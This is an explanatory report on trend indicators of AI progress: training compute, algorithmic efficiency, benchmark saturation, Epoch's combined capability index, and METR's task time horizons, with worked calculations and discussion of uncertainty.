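# Quantitative trend indicators of AI progress: compute, benchmarks and task time horizons

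## What a trend indicator is, and what training compute and efficiency show

Trend indicators of AI progress are measurements that researchers repeat over time to judge how fast AI is advancing and where it may be heading. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, tracks the computing power that goes into AI models and how efficiently developers use it. Epoch AI and the Stanford AI Index also compile scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The research organisation METR rates AI systems by how long human experts take to do the tasks the systems can complete. Forecasters use these series as early evidence of which of several possible futures is unfolding.

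Much of the vocabulary comes from intelligence analysis. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* collects structured techniques for analysts working with incomplete and ambiguous information, and watching a prepared list of indicators is one such technique. An indicator is something observable that analysts track because its value is evidence about what is coming. Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, defined an indicator of X more strictly, as a set of observations that would be very unlikely to occur together without X. A signpost is an indicator value or event that analysts name in advance as a sign that one scenario rather than another is unfolding. Naming it in advance matters because people can afterwards fit almost any number to the story they already favour.

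Diagnostic value is how much more likely an observation is under one scenario than under another. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Zlotnick wrote the rule as R = P × L, where P is the odds before the evidence, L the diagnostic value and R the odds after it. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2, and odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 2. Zlotnick also noted that once a large country is openly threatening a small one, its troops will probably move whether it means to invade or only to frighten, so L falls to about 1. Likewise, even a steep rise in computing power does not change the odds between AI scenarios if it is equally likely under all of them.

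Some indicators measure inputs, such as chips, money and computing power. Others measure performance on tests, and a few measure effects in the world, such as how much work AI does or how much it speeds up research. Inputs are the easiest to count and usually change first, but they are the least direct measure of what people want to know.

Almost all these series grow by a roughly constant factor each year. If that factor is g, the series doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months and grows by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) a year. A series that grows 5× a year therefore doubles every 5.2 months, which is 0.7 OOM a year.

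### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Training compute is the total number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) used to train a model. Developers do not always publish this number, so Epoch AI often has to estimate it, using the methods described in its *Estimation*.

When the design of the model and the amount of training data are public, Epoch AI counts the operations. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter costs about two operations per token on the forward pass through the network. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about four more. Hence the usual rule:

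training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. This gives a training compute of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.1 × 10^23 listed in Epoch AI's database. Some newer models activate only part of the network for each token, so the calculation for those models counts only the active parameters.

The other way to estimate training compute is from the hardware. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. Utilisation is typically 30–50% in large runs because chips lose time to memory bottlenecks and network delays. OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second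 and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Neither method can be used for the most secretive developers, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates assume that compute drives benchmark scores, so they cannot be used as evidence that it does. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any analysis of the relationship.

The database grades its entries by confidence. A "confident" figure should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. The entry for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. At 5× a year, a factor of 31 equals more than two years of growth. Errors this large have little effect on a slope fitted through many models over many years, provided they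 fall on both sides of the true values, but they make it much harder to tell whether the trend changed last year.

### The growth of training compute and its limits

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4× to 6×), for a total increase of about 10,000×. The growth predates the chatbot boom. Across AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

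It is less certain how well this trend describes 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI lists as known is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If Grok 4 was on the trend line, the largest run of December 2026 should be about ten times bigger. That may well be true, but it is an extrapolation. The figure of "5× a year since 2020" is well supported for 2020 to early 2025 and plausible after that.

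Training compute has grown because training runs use more chips, last longer and use faster chips. For models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest. The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, somewhat less than the 4.2× measured directly for the same group, because the database lacks different details for different models.

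Longer training runs cannot add to compute growth indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown by 1.4× a year since 2020, and expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months. A developer with a fixed release date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length L that ends on the fixed date delivers effective compute proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve by 3× a year and the price-performance of hardware by 1.35×, so r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

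On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The limit also depends on how fast methods improve, which is uncertain. If they improve 2× a year instead of 3×, the best length becomes twelve months. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

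Chips are the tighter constraint in the long run. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6× in 2023. The computing power of all installed AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. Frontier training runs have grown faster than both because a few companies have been taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of about 4× a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together held perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power.

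Companies can expand their computing power faster than the world total only until they hold nearly all of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. From then on they can grow only about as fast as the total. For them to keep growing 4× a year, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, from a base that was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

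The squeeze had not begun by late 2026. According to the November figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Not all of that money buys more computation, since the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May. Still, for the years after 2027, chip sales are probably a better early indicator than training compute, because they limit how much compute is available for training.

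### Algorithmic efficiency

As their methods improve, developers also need less compute to reach a fixed level of performance, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers estimate this efficiency indirectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the standard estimate to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. If capability C depends on training compute T through C = A × T, then efficiency A is C divided by T, and any growth in capability that compute does not explain counts as better algorithms.

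The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law, an equation fitted to experiments that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Ho and colleagues extended this law to account for better methods by letting the effective values of N and D grow at a constant exponential rate. They fitted around 90 versions of the extended law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and kept the one that best predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.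 That is an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×.

More recent figures are similar. Epoch AI uses 3× a year in its own calculations, with an interval of 2× to 6×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, lists the eight-month figure alongside a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3× from the falling prices of open models. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the first figure is based on loss, the second on an insider's impression and the third on what customers pay.

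Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, when they tried to trace the total gain to individual inventions. Ho and colleagues' fits imply a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The improvements they tested accounted for less than 10× in total, and they estimated that all the others in the literature added less than another 10×. At small scale, they could therefore account for less than 100× of the 22,000×.

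Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. They trained Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers displaced, at a range of sizes. To reach one level of loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a lower level it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, the gap grew to about 77 times through scale alone. They attribute 88% of the gain they can reconstruct for 2017–2023 (measured in logarithms) to two changes whose benefit grows with scale, the move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

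The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Efficiency relative to an LSTM keeps rising as training compute grows, but much of that rise disappears when the baseline is an early Transformer. This result is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* supports the direction of the result by citing studies of mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. Those studies found efficiency gains of 7× and 20× that increase with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had credited the design with a fixed 2×.

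Forethought, a research group, used projections by Gundlach and colleagues for 2017 to 2025 to estimate how efficiency would have changed if compute had not grown. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute rising as it did, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if every training run had been held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of that slower gain came from the switch to Transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses an extreme version of this dependence on compute as C = min(A, T) × T, where better algorithms (A) raise capability (C) only until they outrun the available compute (T). The same paper also suggests that algorithmic progress may depend less on compute growth than this implies. Researchers may have found methods that work well at scale because they expected more scale, and might have looked for other methods if compute had been fixed. The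 historical record can't settle this, because compute never stopped growing.

Some estimates are far higher than 3×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score on a broad index of capabilities, and estimates that efficiency improves 16× to 60× a year. This counts every kind of improvement, including those made after the main training phase. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, a reader objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods. Measuring from an inefficient model exaggerates the improvement in later ones. This higher range may be a fair estimate of how quickly rivals can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, but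 it is a poor guide to how quickly the best methods improve.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two trends by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. With compute growing 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year. Matching a second-year training run with the first year's methods would therefore take 15 times the first year's compute.

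| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4× | 25 months | 0.15 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| Training compute | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Effective compute | 15× | 3.1 months | 1.18 |

The 15× is a rough estimate. Multiplying the low ends of Epoch AI's two intervals gives 8×, and multiplying the high ends gives 36×. The multiplication also assumes that compute and efficiency are independent, which the work of Gundlach and colleagues gives good reason to doubt. If they were independent, effective compute would still grow 3× a year after training compute stopped growing. If much of the efficiency gain depends on growing compute budgets, effective compute would grow just under 2× a year, equivalent to Forethought's 13-month doubling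 time. Forecasts based on effective compute have the same problem, especially in scenarios where compute and algorithmic progress diverge.

### What compute leaves out

Both series describe mainly pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded post-training from their study, and Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The distinction became important in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Anyone tracking only training compute would have mistaken GPT-5 for a step back.

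Compute spent at run time is also missing. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so their performance depends on how much computation each answer gets. Epoch AI judged the improvement from reasoning models to be as large as that from the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Forethought suspects that these gains also depend on scale, but knows of no study that measures them cleanly. Even an exact count of operations cannot establish whether a model can write a working program or help someone attack a network, which requires testing the model.

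Regulators nevertheless use compute. The EU's AI Act applies a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". A developer can calculate a planned model's training compute before there is a model to test, and Epoch AI considers compute a useful proxy for capability because benchmark performance tends to rise with it. But a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, because the training compute of frontier models grows tenfold every 17 months. Grok 4 used about fifty times the EU's threshold. Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. A higher threshold, though, would exempt some models as capable as those the original was meant to cover, because efficiency improvements reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

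## Benchmark scores, saturation and combined indices

To run a benchmark, researchers give a model each task in a standard form and grade the result. They may compare the answer with a key, run the model's code against tests, or have a person or another model judge the answer. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. It depends partly on the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and how long the model may reason. Laboratories choose these settings differently, so one model can have several published scores on the same benchmark.

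### Why scores flatten

Scores on a single benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Weak models solve only the few easiest tasks, so early improvements barely raise the score. The score climbs quickly once models reach the tasks of medium difficulty, where most of the points are, and slows again when only the hardest remain. A model that improves in equal steps along a logistic function, the standard S-curve, scores 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and then 95%. The two middle steps add 23 points each, while the last adds only 7.

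A benchmark is saturated when scores level off near the ceiling. The test may have no hard tasks left, and the remaining differences between models are harder to distinguish from chance. On a 200-question benchmark, a model that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so another model that scores 97% may have done better only by chance.

A harder test of the same skill can show whether progress has really stalled. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored about one point apart on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten possible answers per question. By early 2026 MMLU-Pro was itself close to saturation, with the 15 best models all scoring between 87% and 91%.

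### Contamination, wrong answer keys and training to the test

Saturation hides real differences between models even when their scores are accurate. Contamination, where test questions get into the training data, inflates scores because a model may recall answers that it could not have worked out. MathArena reduces this risk by testing models on mathematics contests soon after their release. A test with new questions can still be saturated, as the top score on MathArena reached 97% in December 2025.

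Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the score a perfect model would get. If 5% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a model that scores much higher has probably seen the key. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures come from a study that used patterns in models' answers to flag doubtful questions for expert review. The chart labels them "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If so, the error rate across all of GSM8K is probably well below 42%.

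Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using its actual questions. The score is genuine, but it is weak evidence of how well the model does other work. The Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Researchers found that extra training data in the Arena's style improved performance on Arena-based tests. In 2025 critics accused Meta of tuning special variants of its Llama 4 model for leaderboards and perhaps training on test data, which Meta disputed.

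### The Stanford AI Index as an early signal

The AI Index has tracked the field every year since 2017, under a steering committee from universities and industry, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Its benchmark chapter is mostly a compilation of other people's data. The team collects scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements, and assumes that the companies' figures are accurate. Three of the benchmarks in the 2026 edition show how quickly the room for improvement can disappear:

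| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier top score | Later top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 87.7% (late 2024) | 93% (2025) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Multi-step computer work through text commands | 20% (February 2025) | 77.3% (early 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of subjects | under 10% (2024) | 38.3% (2025) |

By the end of 2024, models had passed the human expert score of 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, and a year later they had only a few points left to gain. Scores on Terminal-Bench rose through most of the steep part of their curve in twelve months.

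Scores on the same benchmark can be percentages of different things. The 2026 edition puts performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, at "close to 100%" in 2025, but also gives a top score of 76.8% in February 2026. The first figure is a percentage of the human baseline, while the second is the share of problems solved when every model runs in the same simple agent program.

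A yearly report shows which tests are saturated and which skills lag behind, but it is poorly suited to detecting sudden changes because its newest scores are nine or ten months old by December. Between February and June 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's combined index rose from 156 to 162, a gain that would take more than five months at the recent rate. A report that accepts companies' results without checking them also cannot show whether a surprising score is real.

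### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because single tests wear out so quickly, Epoch AI combines many of them into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presented a version built on nearly 40 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explain the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

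expected score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope of the curve relating score to capability depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

Benchmarks that share some models can be used to compare other models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a model released between the two took both. Suppose also that both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

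| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 5 |

The middle model's 88% on the easy test gives it a capability of 2. Its 12% on the hard test puts it two units below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 4. The new model's 73% puts it one unit above the hard test, at 5. The new model is therefore six units ahead of the old one, and the formula predicts that it would score over 99% on the easy test.

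For the real index, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with fewer than four scores. The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary, since shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the predicted scores. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, but because the zero is arbitrary, these values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

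The fit uses no release dates or training compute, yet the best capability scores rise steadily over time. The formula reproduces individual results fairly well, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. It does not capture specialisation, such as Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because nearly every model is still on the flat bottom of the curve and there is little data to show where the steep part begins.

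A combined index's values also depend on its input data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a version produced outside Epoch AI, gives different values partly because it uses more benchmarks. It also treats each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model, whereas Epoch AI uses a model's best score on each benchmark.

### How much has progress sped up?

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, about 2.3 times the rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Fourteen points is a little over half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found a speed-up of about 1.85 times, from 8.3 points a year before April 2024 to 15.5 after.

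Much of the difference comes from the starting point. The older analysis begins in December 2021, and the newer one begins with GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models that the best score rose only from 126.2 to 127.6 over the following 13 months. A trend that starts there looks flatter than one that includes the rise to GPT-4. However, scores from before 2023 rest on few benchmarks, and Epoch AI found that leaving those scores out did not change its conclusions much.

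The two analyses also divide the data differently. For the older one, Epoch AI fitted two connected lines and placed the break at the date that best fit the data. For the newer one, it sorted models by type and fitted a separate line to each group. The line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, almost five points above the other line, a one-time gain equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. Two connected lines cannot show such a jump, so the older method would represent it as a steeper slope or an earlier break.

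Sorting by type also hides an acceleration among the non-reasoning models. Their best score rose 10 points from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. Each score is uncertain by several points, but the average of 6 a year clearly covers a nearly flat year followed by a fast one. Reasoning models therefore probably do not explain the whole acceleration. This fits the older analysis, which placed the break five months before reasoning models were released.

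The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the older estimate runs from 1.3× to 3.1×, with a break anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would be only about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely when progress had accelerated as when it had not. On the real scores they found a 1.95× speed-up from April 2024, just short of their 2× threshold for detecting an acceleration. This result is hardly independent confirmation, since both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of scores.

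### Does the scale have equal units?

Comparing slopes makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no measure of AI capability meets this condition. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 80 to 90, but the ECI's units come from the curve that Epoch AI assumes. Under the logistic function, a rise in benchmark score from 50% to 73% counts as equal to one from 88% to 95%, and no outside measurement confirms that the two are equal.

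The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capability on their scale tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which rates models by task length. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year on their scale corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6× a year. The data alone cannot establish whether capability itself is growing linearly or exponentially.

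Lewis accepts that replacing the logistic function with another reasonable curve would leave the broad picture much the same. The bigger worry is that benchmarks change along with the models. If the hard test's slope in the invented example above were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put the test's difficulty at 3 and the new model at 3.5, reducing its lead over the old model from 6 units to 4.5. With only one model linking the tests, the scores can't show which slope is right. The real index has far more links, but it still relies on every benchmark following the same basic curve.

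This could account for some of the acceleration in 2024. Researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at about the time reasoning models appeared, which shifted the index towards what those models do best. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, which fits this explanation, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checked the ECI against other measures, including time horizons and a combined mathematics index. Both also accelerated in 2024, while WeirdML, a single benchmark whose make-up did not change, did not. Lewis suspects that the time horizon has a similar change in make-up between its easy and hard tasks, which would make its agreement with the ECI weaker evidence of acceleration.

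The bend should appear at the same score for every developer, whenever they reach it, if it comes from the scale, and on the same date if progress really sped up. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek all passed 128 points between May and December 2024, so the score and the date nearly coincide and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

The best reply to Lewis is that much of what forecasters need does not require equal units. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the ranking of models intact, as Lewis largely grants. It also preserves the time lags between models. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3, a level that an OpenAI model had first passed in March. Moonshot was therefore about four months behind, or three to seven months allowing for the uncertainty in K3's score.

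The equal-units objection also doesn't invalidate predictions about things people can observe. When Ho, Denain and colleagues used their capability scores to predict the logarithm of the time horizon, they got an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Epoch AI's trend predicts a score of about 169 for a record-setting model in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175. In mid-August the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, two points below the trend. A forecaster can count a miss as evidence against the trend without knowing how much capability a point represents. The objection does rule out the unqualified claim that AI is now improving "twice as fast".

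### The cost of harder tests

A stricter scoring rule can leave more room for improvement on an almost saturated test. Suppose a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly five times in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time on a single try, with random errors, then scores only 86%. The stricter score is more useful to anyone who wants to leave a model to work alone.

Measuring how much further the best models could go requires harder tasks, not just stricter scoring, and harder tasks are expensive. Fewer people can write them or check the answers, and each one takes longer. If two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, researchers have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work. At $300 an hour that is $960,000, before the cost of designing the tasks. Contest problems are cheaper because someone else writes them, but models already solve nearly all of them.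 Unsolved research problems are hard enough, but each can be used only once, because a published solution can end up in the training data of later models.

Making a benchmark harder does not delay saturation by much either. FrontierMath contains problems that can take experienced mathematicians hours or days, yet the top score on its hardest tier rose from near zero in 2024 to 31% by the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. METR's suite of timed tasks is also approaching saturation. If models improve as fast on the next test as they did on Terminal-Bench, and that test takes a year to build, they may be able to solve most of its tasks by the time it is ready.

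## METR's time horizon: tasks timed against human experts

METR measures AI ability in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of estimates, explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI runs. A model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. METR doesn't count a long list of small jobs as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

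### How METR times the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The 66 shortest are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours. One is to write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and another is to write code that makes a trading simulator run 30 times faster (8 hours). The other seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning. A program scores every attempt.

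METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and timed them. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give two hours. A single very slow attempt affects this mean less than it would an ordinary average. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable human times and used its researchers' estimates.

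The people METR timed were new to the code they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a two-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who knows the project between 7 and 24 minutes.

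### From success rates to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and marked each run as a success or a failure. Many tasks come in families of similar ones, so they gave less weight to each member of a large family. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. They then fitted a curve for each model:

success rate = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the logistic function from the ECI, so the predicted success rate is 50% when t equals h. Unlike Epoch AI, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human experts, so its results are in hours.

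For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon, the length at which the curve predicts success four times in five, is about 1 hour 10 minutes. Setting the success rate to 80% and rearranging the formula gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

so β is about 0.6. The rest of the curve follows from h and β:

| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
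|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 74% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The curve is shallow, so doubling the length of a task from 12 to 24 hours lowers the model's success rate by only ten percentage points, but anyone who needs it to succeed 95% of the time can give it only five-minute tasks. The five-minute figure is rough. METR does not publish horizons for very high success rates, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

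The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one task can be far from even. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks suit the model, and retrying a failed task often won't help.

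### How the trend has steepened

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and found roughly a straight line, which means exponential growth. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

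In January 2026 METR released a new version of its task suite, with 228 tasks. The time horizon's doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as with the old tasks for a matching set of models. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days with the new tasks, down from 165 with the old ones. The new tasks lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

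In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that the new suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next update, on 20 November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9), or growth of about 10× a year (range 5× to 50×). By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a work week, according to a report in The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

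| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| First paper, models since 2019 | 6.8 months | 3.4× |
| January 2026 version, since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6× |
| January 2026 version, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9× |
| January 2026 version, since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17× |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10× |

The November interval excludes the first paper's seven-month doubling time, so recent growth is almost certainly faster than the long-run average. But the interval includes the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it is not evidence of further acceleration during 2026.

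Kinniment and colleagues expect a horizon of 200 hours in July 2027 if the trend continues. Going from a 40-hour week to 200 hours takes 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the central rate, five at the fast end of the interval and eleven at the slow end. Kwa and colleagues had projected that the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The new trend line crosses 167 hours around June 2027, a year before that range begins.

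Both projections assume steady exponential growth. An exponential fitted the first paper's data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. The choice was less clear with the January 2026 data. A reanalysis on LessWrong, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves that matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

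### Work that a program cannot score

Almost everything described so far depends on tasks that a program can score. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where success is easy to check. The time horizon could therefore grow faster than models' ability to do work that is harder to check.

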